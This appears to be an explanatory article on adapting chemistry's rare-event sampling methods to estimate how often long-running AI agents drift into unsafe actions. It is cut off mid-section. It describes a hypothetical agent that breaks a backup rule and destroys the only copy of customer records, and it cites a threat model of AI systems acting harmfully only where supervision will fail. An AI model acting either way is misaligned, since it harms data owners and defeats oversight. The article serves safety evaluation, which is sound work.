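# Sampling rare trajectories in which long-horizon AI agents drift into unsafe behaviour

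## What a rare agent failure is and why ordinary testing misses it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hours. Most runs end harmlessly. Rare-event sampling is a family of simulation methods for studying what a system does only very rarely. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the first such method in 1951, in a paper on particle transmission. Chemists now use methods derived from it to study events such as the first droplet forming in a vapour, which takes far longer than the movements of individual molecules. Researchers have begun to try these methods on language models, to find the few runs in which an agent does harm and to estimate how often they occur.

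In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent to free two terabytes on its file servers by the end of the day. Its one safety rule is never to delete a backup without asking a person. For 120 steps the agent lists folders, compresses logs and removes duplicates, and twice it stops to ask about a backup. By then the record of its work is too long for the model to read at once, so the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary. The summary keeps the two-terabyte target but reduces the rule to "take care with backups". At step 140 the agent moves a folder called "old_snapshots" into a temporary directory. At step 171 a disk-full error interrupts it. At step 188 it empties the temporary directory, deleting the only copy of last month's customer records.

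Few of the steps before the last look alarming. In nearly all other runs from the same instructions, the accident doesn't happen, because the rule is copied into the summary word for word, the disk has room to spare, or the agent looks inside the folder first. The accident is an example of drift, a departure from a safety rule or the assigned goal that develops over many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, lists "quietly drifting from the goal they were given" among the failures that no single-step benchmark reveals. Several groups have since measured drift that happens often enough to count. The storage accident is harder to study because even a test that follows the agent through all 188 steps will almost always end safely.

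### The agent as a random process

Both the language model and its environment introduce chance into the run. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from an identical start can therefore diverge at any token. In the environment, a network connection may time out or a colleague may save a large file at the wrong moment.

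A run is one complete sequence of an agent's outputs and its environment's responses, from the first prompt to the end. Chemists would say trajectory or path. Write $s$ for the starting situation, which takes in the instructions, the files on the servers and whatever else is in place at the first prompt. Write $a_t$ for the agent's output at step $t$, $o_t$ for the environment's response, and $h_t$ for the history, meaning everything before step $t$. A run of $T$ steps then has the probability

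$$P(\text{run}) = P(s)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)\;P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of the starting situation, multiplied by the probability of each agent output given the history and the probability of each environment response given the history and that output. The probability of each agent output is itself a product, with one term for each token.

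The formula also has to account for the summary that omitted the safety rule. Chen and colleagues distinguish the agent, which is the model and the procedure that turns its outputs into actions, from the harness, which is the surrounding software that runs tools, manages memory and retries failed commands. It is simplest to treat everything the harness does, including writing that summary, as part of the environment's responses. A new harness then changes the probability of the accident even if the model stays the same, so a failure rate describes the agent and harness together.

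The path ensemble is the set of possible runs together with the probability of each. It depends on which sources of randomness the researchers allow to vary, and this differs between studies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and vary only the model's token draws, so their version of the formula has no starting term or environment term. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes its problem statement from Wu and Hilton (2025), who instead draw the inputs at random from a specified distribution and ask how often the model's output has some property.

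These choices can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose that one storage job in 10,000 contains a misleadingly named folder, and that the agent destroys records in one run in 100 of those jobs and never in the others. The agent's users will then see a failure rate of one in a million across all jobs, but a tester who repeats a single job will measure either one in 100 or zero.

A harmful event is the set of runs that a stated rule or judge counts as unsafe, and its probability $p$ is the sum of $P(\text{run})$ over that set. The judge is the program or model that decides whether a run, or part of one, is unsafe. For the storage job, a short program could search the logs for a backup that the agent deleted without first asking a person. Many harms need a model as judge, and then false alarms distort the estimate of $p$ far more than misses do. If the real event occurs once in a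 million runs, a judge that wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms for each real event. A judge that misses one real event in five lowers the estimate by only 20%.

A verdict at the end of a run doesn't show how close a safe run came to failure. Chen and colleagues report that, across the literature on long tasks, a single pass/fail check becomes less informative as the task lengthens, and researchers respond by scoring the individual steps. In rare-event work, the step-level score is called an order parameter, or in some papers a reaction coordinate. It is a number computed from an intermediate state that measures how far the run has moved toward the event. For the storage agent, it might be the number of backup files now outside their original folder, or a judge model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how loosely the agent is treating the rule.

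The ideal order parameter is the committor, the probability that a run continued from a given state will reach the event. "State" here has to mean everything that bears on the continuation, including the files and any unfinished processes as well as the transcript. In the imagined run the committor might stand at one in a million at the first prompt, one in 2,000 once the summary has lost the rule, and one in five when the snapshots land in the temporary directory. (The numbers are invented.) Writing $q$ for the committor, and letting $h_t$ stand for the full state, its value at any step is the average of its possible values one step later:

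$$q(h_t) = \sum_{a_t,\,o_t} P(a_t \mid h_t)\;P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)\;q(h_{t+1}).$$

Yang and colleagues write down this recursion for text alone, without using the chemists' name for it, and explain why nobody can compute it directly. Even GPT-2 Small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs. Also, when the starting situation is fixed, the committor at the first prompt is $p$ itself, so anyone who knew the committor everywhere would already know $p$. In practice, an order parameter is a guess at the committor and may be a bad one.

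An evaluator can still estimate the committor at a chosen state by starting many copies of the run from there. At the state where one continuation in five ends in the deletion, 100 copies give an estimate with a standard error of about four percentage points. If the same 100 copies started from the first prompt, all would almost certainly end safely. A useful estimate therefore takes few runs from states near the failure but impractically many from states far from it, and much of rare-event sampling exploits that difference.

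### Why counting fails

Direct sampling means running the system many times independently and counting the events. Ordinary safety testing is direct sampling with a modest number of runs. If $K$ of $N$ runs reach the event, the estimate of $p$ is $K/N$, and its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The relative error $e$ is the typical error of an estimate divided by the true value. For small $p$ this gives

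$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{1}{p\,e^2}.$$

For a one-in-a-million event and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is $1/(10^{-6} \times 0.01)$, or 100 million runs. A 10% error requires about 100 observed events, however rare they are, and each event takes $1/p$ runs on average to observe. If a run lasts an hour, 100 million runs take roughly 11,400 years of agent time. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total agent time. Tolerating a 50% error reduces the number to four million runs, which is still far more than a test of long tasks could normally include.

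Most tests of a well-behaved agent end with no failures, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the true probability of failure per run is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$, or approximately $e^{-pN}$. That chance falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so zero failures in $N$ runs gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/N$. Ten thousand runs is a large test for tasks that last hours, yet even if all of them are clean, the upper bound is about three in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

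Even that bound covers only the ensemble that the testers sampled. If their runs stop at step 50, or their harness never shortens the history, a clean result is little evidence against an accident at step 188. AISI raises the more troubling possibility that a system intending to subvert human supervision acts harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. The failure is then rare because the situation is rare, which the terms $P(s)$ and $P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ capture, and the agent might be almost certain to act harmfully once the situation arises. Repeating one fixed prompt a billion times would never expose this behaviour unless the prompt happened to contain such a situation.

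### Low rates at the scale of deployment

Whether a developer can accept a failure rate of one in a million runs depends on how many runs take place. OpenAI, for example, said at its developer day in September 2026 that its two agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so agent use could still grow a lot. However, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that an earlier count for the same products was a company estimate of weekly users and did not measure how many agents they ran.

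The table assumes that each of the 35 million users starts one run a week. For each rate, it shows the resulting number of events and how much direct sampling is needed to measure the rate or rule it out.

| Probability per run | Runs to measure it at 10% error | Clean runs to bound it at 95% | Expected events in 35 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million | 35 |
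| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion | 0.035 |

On these assumptions, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per run happens 35 times a week, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance happens nearly twice a year. Ten thousand test runs without an accident would be compatible with as many as 10,500 accidents a week.

An estimate of one run per user is probably too low. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found in Codex usage data that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The jobs are also getting longer. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users with at least one request that would take an experienced person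 over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

Longer jobs tend to have more steps, and each step is another chance for an accident. If every step carried the same risk of one in 100 million, a run of 200 steps would carry a risk of about two in a million, and testers could measure the failure rate in short runs and scale it up. This doesn't work when an agent drifts, because the risk at each step then depends on earlier ones. In the storage job, the risk at step 188 depends on what happened at steps 120 and 140, so the failure rate in short runs may be a poor guide to the rate in long ones.

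### Finding a failure, estimating its rate and learning its routes

Looking for rare failures can mean any of three tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the others.

Finding one example of a failure is the least demanding goal, because the tester can use any method, such as rewriting the prompt, planting a misleading file or editing the agent's history. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, has this goal. Engineers can use the example to reproduce and repair the failure. But Yang and colleagues point out that an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Showing that a failure is possible also establishes little, because a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every token some positive probability and can therefore produce almost any text, including destructive commands.

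To estimate the probability, an investigator must know how much weight each harmful run carries in the ensemble of interest, and must not have missed any large group of harmful runs. Missing a group can go unnoticed. If every sampled accident involves a faulty summary, but the agent also destroys backups in some way that the sampling never reached, repeated estimates may agree with one another and still be far too low. Yang and colleagues intend such estimates to help developers decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to direct repairs and human oversight.

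To learn the typical routes to failure is to learn how probability is distributed among the harmful runs. If the harmful event has total probability $p$, each harmful run has probability $P(\text{run})/p$ given that the event occurred. Suppose that nine in ten of the runs that destroy storage involve a safety rule that was shortened in a summary, and the rest involve a mistyped folder name. Fixing the summaries would then remove most of the danger. A red team that found only one run with a mistyped name would have found a real failure, but would probably lead the engineers to fix the less common cause first. Transition path sampling, a random walk over whole paths that changes part of the current path and accepts or rejects the result, collects harmful runs in their proper proportions, but estimating $p$ requires further calculation.

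Two other methods estimate the probability directly. One is importance sampling, which draws runs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then reweights each run to recover its original probability. If the proposal makes a certain harmful run 1,000 times as likely, that run counts for a thousandth in the estimate. Yang and colleagues explain that the method is unreliable when the original model produces a kind of harmful run that the proposal hardly ever produces. The few samples of that kind carry enormous weights, so the estimate swings wildly or collapses.

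Splitting copies runs that have moved toward the event and drops others, without changing the agent's probabilities. The runs are weighted to keep the probability estimate correct. An event with probability one in a million might then be reached through six successive stages, each with probability one in ten. Forward flux sampling, from chemistry, works this way, and so does the weighted ensemble, which groups partial runs into bins at fixed checkpoints and redistributes copies among the bins. All of these methods need an order parameter, a measure of how far a run has moved toward the event. A poor choice will waste copies on runs that aren't getting closer to it.

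## Ions separating in water: path sampling in its original field

In 1999 Geissler, Dellago and Chandler used transition path sampling, the random walk over whole paths, to simulate two oppositely charged ions, sodium and chloride, separating in water. They found that a pair in contact stays together for about 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on average, or some 10,000 simulation steps of two femtoseconds each. Separation is hardly rare by the standards of the field, and chemists can now simulate it directly. This makes the ion pair a useful case, because short direct simulations can show where a plausible order parameter fails.

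### Why the distance between the ions is not enough

The obvious order parameter is the distance between the two ions. The model in *Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation and interpretable analysis* (Okada, Okada and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as associated below 3.2 ångströms and as separated above 4.3. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The least probable distance in between is about 3.6 ångströms, so free energy, which is higher for less probable states, peaks there. It seems natural to treat that peak as the halfway point, from which a pair is as likely to separate as to come back together.

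Transition state theory, the standard way to calculate reaction rates, relies on this picture. It multiplies the probability of finding the pair at the peak by the speed at which pairs cross it, and it counts every crossing as a completed separation. For the 1999 model, it predicted that pairs would stay together for about 3 picoseconds instead of the correct 20, overestimating the rate nearly sevenfold. Geissler and colleagues traced the error to free-energy barriers in the surrounding water, which the distance between the ions does not capture. They also found that the true halfway states covered a broad range of distances.

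Chemists check an order parameter directly with the committor histogram test. For a molecule, the committor is the probability of reaching the final state before returning to the initial one. For the ions, the test has six steps:

1. Define the two end states by rules that a program can check, such as distances below 3.2 and above 4.3 ångströms.
2. Find the value of the order parameter at the free-energy peak. One way is umbrella sampling, which holds the ions near each of a series of distances with an artificial spring and then corrects for the spring's effect.
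3. Collect at least a few hundred configurations (arrangements of all the atoms) at that value, in the proportions in which they would occur in an ordinary simulation. The water must be free to vary.
4. Remove the spring and start $N$ independent runs from each configuration. For each run, draw new velocities for all the atoms from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the spread of velocities at a fixed temperature. Stop the run when it reaches either end state.
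5. For each configuration, divide the number of runs that ended in separation by $N$. This is the estimated committor.
6. Plot a histogram of the estimates.

If the distance captured everything that matters, the histogram of committors would have a single narrow peak near one half. A narrow peak somewhere else would mean that distance is a good order parameter but the halfway point is in the wrong place. Peaks near 0 and 1 would mean that the outcome is already nearly certain in most configurations and depends on something other than distance.

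Some spread is unavoidable, because each estimate comes from a limited number of runs. Writing $q$ for the true committor and $\hat q$ for its estimate,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]}{N}.$$

The second term is counting noise from the finite number of runs. With 100 runs per configuration and a true committor of one half everywhere, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten runs it would be 0.16, and a good order parameter could look mediocre. If half of the configurations had a committor of 0 and the other half 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for any number of runs.

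Geissler and colleagues ran this test with the ions held at the free-energy peak, and the histogram had pronounced peaks at 0 and 1 with little in between. Okada and colleagues repeated it with 7,600 configurations and 100 one-picosecond runs from each, a total of 0.76 microseconds of simulated time. Their estimates also clustered towards 0 and 1. However, they let the distance between the ions vary from 3.2 to 4.3 ångströms, so some of the spread in their estimates comes from distance itself. The 1999 test by Geissler and colleagues is therefore the cleaner demonstration.

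The missing variable was the arrangement of the water. In the 1999 simulations, the sodium ion mostly had five water molecules around it when the pair was about to fall back together, and six when the pair was about to separate. The surroundings of the chloride ion hardly differed. A pair at 3.6 ångströms may therefore be almost certain to separate or almost certain to fall back, depending on whether a sixth water molecule has moved in beside the sodium.

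Later researchers have disagreed about how much of the water matters. Okada and colleagues recount that Ballard and Dellago held the nearby water in place as well as the ions, and that the histogram gathered around one half only as they extended the fixed region from the first shell of water molecules to the third. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) reviews work by Mullen, Shea and Peters, who searched many descriptions of the water for better order parameters. When they chose the one that best predicted the committor, the histogram narrowed around one half, but the transmission coefficient fell from 0.29 to about 0.07. Multiplying the rate from transition state theory by this coefficient corrects for pairs that recross the peak. The committor in this test averages over velocities, so an order parameter can predict it well and still fluctuate across the halfway point. When the search also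 accounted for motion, it selected the distance between the ions, the density of water between them and the number of water molecules touching both.

*Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in alanine dipeptide, a much simpler molecule with two stable shapes that two of its internal angles distinguish well. At the free-energy peak for those two angles, the committor histogram is almost flat. It peaks at one half only when researchers add a third angle. A quantity that distinguishes the beginning from the end may therefore be a poor measure of progress between them.

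### Transition path sampling

Geissler and colleagues could discover the water's role because their method did not require them to guess it first. Transition path sampling needs a rule for recognising each end state, here $A$ for ions in contact and $B$ for ions apart, and one path from $A$ to $B$. This first path need not be typical, because the random walk moves from it towards more probable ones. Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, mention two ways to make a first path: adding artificial forces to the simulation or interpolating between the end states.

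Most steps of the walk are shooting moves. The program picks a random moment on the current path, called the shooting point, and often changes the velocities of the atoms slightly. It then simulates forward until the ions reach $A$ or $B$. It also simulates backward, by reversing all the velocities, running the ordinary simulation and reading the result in reverse order. The two halves joined together form a candidate path. If one end lies in $A$ and the other in $B$, the candidate is a new transition. If both ends lie in the same state, the program rejects the candidate and counts the old path once more.

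To produce paths in the right proportions, the program must also reject some candidates that do make the transition. The rule follows from the probability of a path. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009), in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*, write it as

$$P(\text{path}) = \rho(x_0)\; p(x_0 \to x_1)\; p(x_1 \to x_2)\,\cdots\, p(x_{n-1} \to x_n),$$

where $\rho(x_0)$ is the probability density of the starting configuration and each $p$ is the probability of one simulation step. This is the molecular counterpart of the formula for an agent's run, with $\rho(x_0)$ in place of the probability of the starting situation.

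At equilibrium, molecular motion obeys the same statistics forward and backward. The probability of a path can therefore also be written starting from the shooting point, as the probability of that point times the probability of the forward half times the probability of the backward half. The shooting move generates the two halves with exactly these probabilities. When the program compares the old path with the candidate, everything cancels except the chance of having picked that shooting point, which is $1/L$ for a path of $L$ steps and $1/L'$ for a candidate of $L'$ steps. For random dynamics and an unchanged shooting point, Negedly, Falkner and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*, give the resulting rule as

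$$P_{\text{acc}}[X \to X'] = H_{AB}[X']\,\min\!\left\{1, \frac{L}{L'}\right\},$$

where $H_{AB}$ is 1 if the candidate connects $A$ to $B$ and 0 otherwise. If the current path has 400 steps, the program always accepts a connecting candidate of 300 steps and accepts one of 500 steps four times in five.

After many moves, the accepted paths, including repeats, sample the transition path ensemble. Each kind of path makes up the same share of the sample as it would of the transitions in an extremely long ordinary simulation. Researchers can then look for features the paths share, or run the committor histogram test on configurations taken from them.

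The acceptance rule does not depend on progress between $A$ and $B$, so the walk generates paths without an order parameter. To calculate how often the transition happens, however, chemists need a further simulation that uses one. The standard method also requires a known distribution of starting configurations, $\rho(x_0)$, and dynamics that can run backward.

If the shooting point has committor $q$, the two halves of the new path end in different states with probability $2q(1-q)$. This is one half when $q$ is 0.5, but only about 2% when $q$ is 0.01, so most shots from near either end of a path fail. If users knew the committor, they could shoot from points where it is near 0.5. They can also adjust how much they change the velocities. A tiny change nearly always gives a valid path that is almost identical to the last one, while a large change gives a very different path that usually fails.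 Dellago, Bolhuis and Chandler (1999) calculated that sampling is most efficient when about 40% of moves are accepted.

Because each path is generated from the one before it, successive paths resemble each other, and the steps of a single walk cannot run in parallel. This is especially a problem when there are several routes. Minh and Sarupria (2026), in *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning*, explain that the walk finds a new route only if it happens to shoot from near the boundary between routes, which may be very unlikely. A long walk can therefore produce thousands of valid transitions and still miss all those that follow another route.

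### Forward flux sampling

For many systems, such as networks of genes and proteins in a cell, nobody knows the distribution of starting configurations, and the dynamics have no valid reverse. *Sampling rare switching events in biochemical networks*, by Allen, Warren and ten Wolde, introduced forward flux sampling for these cases, a splitting method in which the copies always run forward.

The user chooses an order parameter $\lambda$ and a series of increasing values of it, $\lambda_0, \lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$, called interfaces. The initial state $A$ lies below $\lambda_0$, and the final state $B$ lies above $\lambda_n$. The interfaces must be placed so that every run from $A$ to $B$ crosses all of them in order, although runs may also fall back.

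The method starts with an ordinary simulation in $A$, where small fluctuations often carry the system over the first interface, $\lambda_0$, and back. The program counts the outward crossings and saves the complete configuration at each one. The number of crossings divided by the simulated time is the flux $\Phi_0$, the rate at which runs leave $A$ through $\lambda_0$.

The program then repeatedly picks one of the saved configurations at random and runs it forward until it reaches $\lambda_1$ or returns to $A$. The fraction that reach $\lambda_1$ estimates the first crossing probability, and their final configurations become the starting points for the next stage. The same procedure goes on from interface to interface until some runs reach $B$. The rate of transitions is then

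$$k_{AB} = \Phi_0 \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P(\lambda_{i+1} \mid \lambda_i),$$

where $P(\lambda_{i+1} \mid \lambda_i)$ is the probability that a run that came from $A$ and has just reached $\lambda_i$ for the first time will reach $\lambda_{i+1}$ before it returns to $A$. If runs leave $A$ once per nanosecond and each of six crossing probabilities is one in ten, the transition happens about once per million nanoseconds, or once per millisecond. By tracing successful runs back through their starting points, the user also recovers complete paths from $A$ to $B$.

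Sampling in stages can take far fewer trials than direct sampling. If $M$ trial runs start at each interface, and all the starting points there are equally likely to lead to the next interface, the squared relative error of each estimated crossing probability $P$ is $(1-P)/(PM)$. These squared errors add across stages. For six stages, each with a crossing probability of 0.1, the total is $54/M$, so a relative error of 10% takes 5,400 trials per stage, or 32,400 in all. Direct sampling of this one-in-a-million event would take 100 million trials to reach the same relative error.

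In practice, the speedup from forward flux sampling depends on the system. Allen, Warren and ten Wolde tested it on a model of two genes that repress each other, which occasionally flips from one stable state to the other. They chose a version that they could still simulate directly, and both methods gave consistent flipping rates. Forward flux sampling was three to six times faster than direct simulation for a switch that flipped fairly often, and 40 to 90 times faster for one that flipped about 45 times less often. Its computing time did not grow as the flips became rarer.

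Forward flux sampling works without time reversal because each new run continues, under the system's ordinary rules, from a saved configuration that already has a real history, so there is no need to reconstruct one. In their 2009 review, Allen and colleagues add that the final state need not be stable. The method requires some randomness, since otherwise all runs from one saved configuration would be identical.

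The method's weakness is that it needs an order parameter from the start. The product formula is valid for any order parameter that meets the conditions on the interfaces, so in principle a bad choice only makes the calculation slower. Allen and colleagues warn that in practice it can also give wrong answers when few paths are sampled. For the ion pair, with distance as the order parameter, the configurations saved at 3.6 ångströms would include many in which the water is wrongly arranged and the ions are about to fall back together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one in 1,000 had the arrangement needed for separation and the program saved 100. About nine times in ten, the saved set would contain no configuration with that arrangement. Running more trials from the same set would not help, and most repeats of the whole calculation would give similar rates that were far too low.

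Yuan, Sule and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry*, show how the choice of order parameter affects rate estimates for clusters of seven and eight atoms. They ran forward flux sampling with a committor computed from a simplified, machine-learned model of each cluster, and the rates agreed with direct simulation. Rates based on a standard handmade description of the clusters also agreed. A third description, from a statistical method for separating groups, gave notably larger errors for the eight-atom cluster. A poorly chosen order parameter, whether learned or handmade, can therefore make the rate estimate inaccurate, and a learned one is not automatically better.

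### Learning the committor from sampled paths

Even a failed shooting move gives useful information. If both halves of a candidate path end in $A$, the shooting point probably has a low committor. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments*, Jung, Covino and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on these outcomes while the path sampling was still running, and used its committor estimates to guide the choice of the next shooting points. Their method is called AIMMD (Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Mechanism Discovery).

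The training is ordinary statistics of coin tosses with an unknown bias. For each configuration $x$, the network computes a number $z(x)$, and the estimated committor is $q(x) = 1/(1+e^{-z(x)})$. If $a_i$ of the runs from shooting point $x_i$ ended in $A$ and $b_i$ ended in $B$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\, b_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{-z(x_i)}\right) + a_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{z(x_i)}\right) \right].$$

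This makes the observed outcomes as probable as possible. In terms of $z$, the step from a committor of 0.001 to 0.01 is about as large as the step from 0.01 to 0.1, so the network can learn differences between small probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero.

Jung and colleagues applied this to lithium and chloride ions in water. The network received the distance between the ions and 220 numbers describing the water around them. Its predictions for 763 unseen configurations agreed with committors measured by 500 runs from each. A simplified formula using only the distance worked when the ions were far apart but failed near contact, where the water matters most. This agrees with the 1999 result for sodium chloride, but here the network learned that the water was important without a researcher suggesting which feature to look at.

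Töpfer and colleagues applied AIMMD to a harder case, a chemical reaction in which part of the light-sensitive molecule retinal twists around a double bond. The twist angle is the obvious order parameter, and it separates the two end states, but it does not describe the crossing accurately because some atoms also bend out of the plane. The group generated 32,727 paths, and about 3,000 of them (9.1%) were transitions. To check the learned committor, they took 442 structures from an independent run and fired 200 two-way shots from each. The predictions were highly accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98.

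The check took 88,400 shots, well over twice as many paths as the sampling that produced the training data. Even so, two hundred two-way shots from a state give only 400 runs, too few to distinguish a committor of one in 10,000 from one in a million. For states that far from the event, researchers have to rely on the network's estimate or build up their own in stages.

Okada and colleagues obtained a weaker result for sodium chloride, using configurations from umbrella sampling instead of sampled paths. Their network took 1,296 descriptions of the water as inputs, and its predictions explained 77% of the variation in the committor, with a typical error of 0.13. Counting noise from 100 runs accounts for at most 0.05 of that error. The most influential inputs described the oxygen atoms around the sodium ion, which fits the finding about five and six water molecules. Inputs that extended to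 the third shell contributed little, although Ballard and Dellago had needed that shell to make the histogram peak at one half. The group suggests that the arrangement of the nearest water already reflects the behaviour of more distant water.

Minh and Sarupria raise two objections to AIMMD. First, it does not include the committor histogram test, so it does not guarantee that configurations with the same predicted committor behave alike. Töpfer and colleagues checked this for retinal and found that the measured committors near the predicted halfway point formed a single peak at 0.5. Second, a walk that misses a route supplies no training data about it, so the network may be accurate on every sampled path but wrong about the missing ones. Starting several walks from different initial paths helps only if those paths already follow different routes.

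Newer versions try to remove the dependence of each path on the last. Negedly and colleagues combine the learned committor with a second network that generates independent shooting points near the halfway region. This performed substantially better than standard transition path sampling in tests on a two-dimensional toy model and a model polymer, but its performance on a system as complicated as ions in water is not yet known. Other methods learn the committor from segments of ordinary trajectories instead of shooting outcomes. According to *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026), researchers still need to compare how much simulation the two approaches require for the same accuracy.

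### Which properties of molecules an agent shares

Molecules have several properties that make these methods work, and a language-model agent has only some of them.

The first is a pair of stable end states. Ions in contact and ions apart both tend to stay as they are, so a run that starts in between soon settles into one state or the other, and the program can stop it. The storage agent from the earlier example has a stable harmful state, because nothing it does later can restore the only copy of the customer records. But it has no stable safe state, since an agent that has followed the rule for 140 steps can still break it at step 188. A trial run therefore has to continue until the job ends, and the committor also depends on how much of the job is left. Some kinds of drift lack a stable harmful state too, because an agent that wanders from its goal may return to it.

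Agents only partly satisfy the requirement of a known dynamical law. Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate the probability of every token. Nobody can calculate the probability that a colleague will save a large file at step 171, though a test environment can generate such events at random. This is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because forward flux sampling only has to run the system, and the step probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule for shooting moves. The tester also chooses the prompt that starts each run, so the distribution of starting points is known, unlike in a network of genes. However, the shooting-point generator of Negedly and colleagues needs a formula for the probability of an intermediate state, such as a half-finished job, and no such formula exists for agents.

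A molecule's state is easy to copy because it is a list of positions and velocities. An agent's state can be copied if a test environment that the tester can save contains everything that affects the continuation, including the files, the running processes and any summary the harness has written. This isn't possible once the agent has emailed a real person or changed a record in somebody else's system.

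Forward flux sampling needs randomness, which agents normally have. But if a developer sets an agent to always choose the most probable token, runs from the same saved state will differ only if the environment does. Chemists solve the same problem in deterministic simulations by adding a weak random disturbance that hardly affects the motion, as Allen and colleagues describe.

Agents clearly lack the property of time reversal. There is no practical way to start from step 140 and generate, with the correct probabilities, the earlier steps that might have led there. A path sampler for text can keep the beginning of a run and regenerate the rest, but a shot from step 140 then leaves the earlier faulty summary unchanged. Forward flux sampling and the weighted ensemble avoid this problem because they only run forward, but they need a good order parameter from the start.

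The committor histogram test does not need time reversal either. A tester could save several hundred states in which the storage agent has moved the same number of backup files, continue each one 100 times, and see whether the deletions are spread evenly among the states or come from a few whose summaries have lost the safety rule. This would work only for states fairly close to the accident, because if the chance of deletion is one in 2,000, a hundred continuations will usually show none.

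## Transition path sampling applied to a small language model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) built a path sampler that keeps the beginning of a text completion and regenerates the rest. They used it to estimate how often a language model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Such text is harmless, but the problem resembles a safety test because training has made one kind of output rare and the testers want to know how rare.

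The model, TinyStories-8M, has only eight million parameters, so a university group can generate millions of texts with it. The group fixed the prompt, "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc", and let the model write 100 more tokens. Only the token draws varied. For each text they measured one of two quantities. The first was the automated readability index,

$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43,$$

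which rises with longer words and longer sentences. A score of 1 suits a child of five or six, and 14 suits a university student. The second was the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion. Either quantity, written $\phi$ below, serves as the order parameter, although it scores finished texts and not intermediate states.

### Cutting and regenerating a text

The random walk starts from an ordinary completion. At each step, the program picks a random token, keeps everything up to it and has the model rewrite the rest. It then scores the new text and either accepts it or keeps the old text and counts it again.

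In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues give a short example in which the walk favours difficult text. The current text is "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86. The program cuts the text after "blue", and the model produces "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling.", which the program accepts because it scores higher, at 2.26. The next proposal ends in "cloudy" instead of "dazzling" and scores 0.91. The program would accept this drop with probability 0.87, but it draws the random number 0.94, so it keeps the text ending in "dazzling".

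The appendix to the paper gives the acceptance rule for a move from text $x$ to text $x'$:

$$P_{\text{acc}}[x \to x'] = \min\left\{1,\; e^{-\lambda[\phi(x')-\phi(x)]}\,\frac{L}{L'}\right\}.$$

Here $L$ and $L'$ are the lengths of the two texts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the preference, with negative values favouring high scores. The acceptance probability of 0.87 in the example corresponds to $\lambda \approx -0.1$. In the main experiment every completion had 100 tokens, so the length factor was 1.

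The rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the general method for such walks. As in the chemists' rule, the step probabilities cancel, so the program doesn't need the tokens' probabilities. The exponential replaces the strict test of whether a path connects the two end states.

This move is the forward half of the shooting move used in chemistry. It doesn't need time reversal, because all the texts start from the same prompt and regenerating from a cut near the beginning can produce almost any of them. However, the published pseudocode always keeps the first token of the completion, so a walk can never change it. This restriction does little harm here, because the next token after "rhinoc" is almost certain. It would matter for an agent whose first token ruled out some routes to an accident.

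### The tilted distribution

A long enough walk draws texts from a tilted distribution, in which the original probability $p(x)$ of each completion is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}$:

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_x e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x).$$

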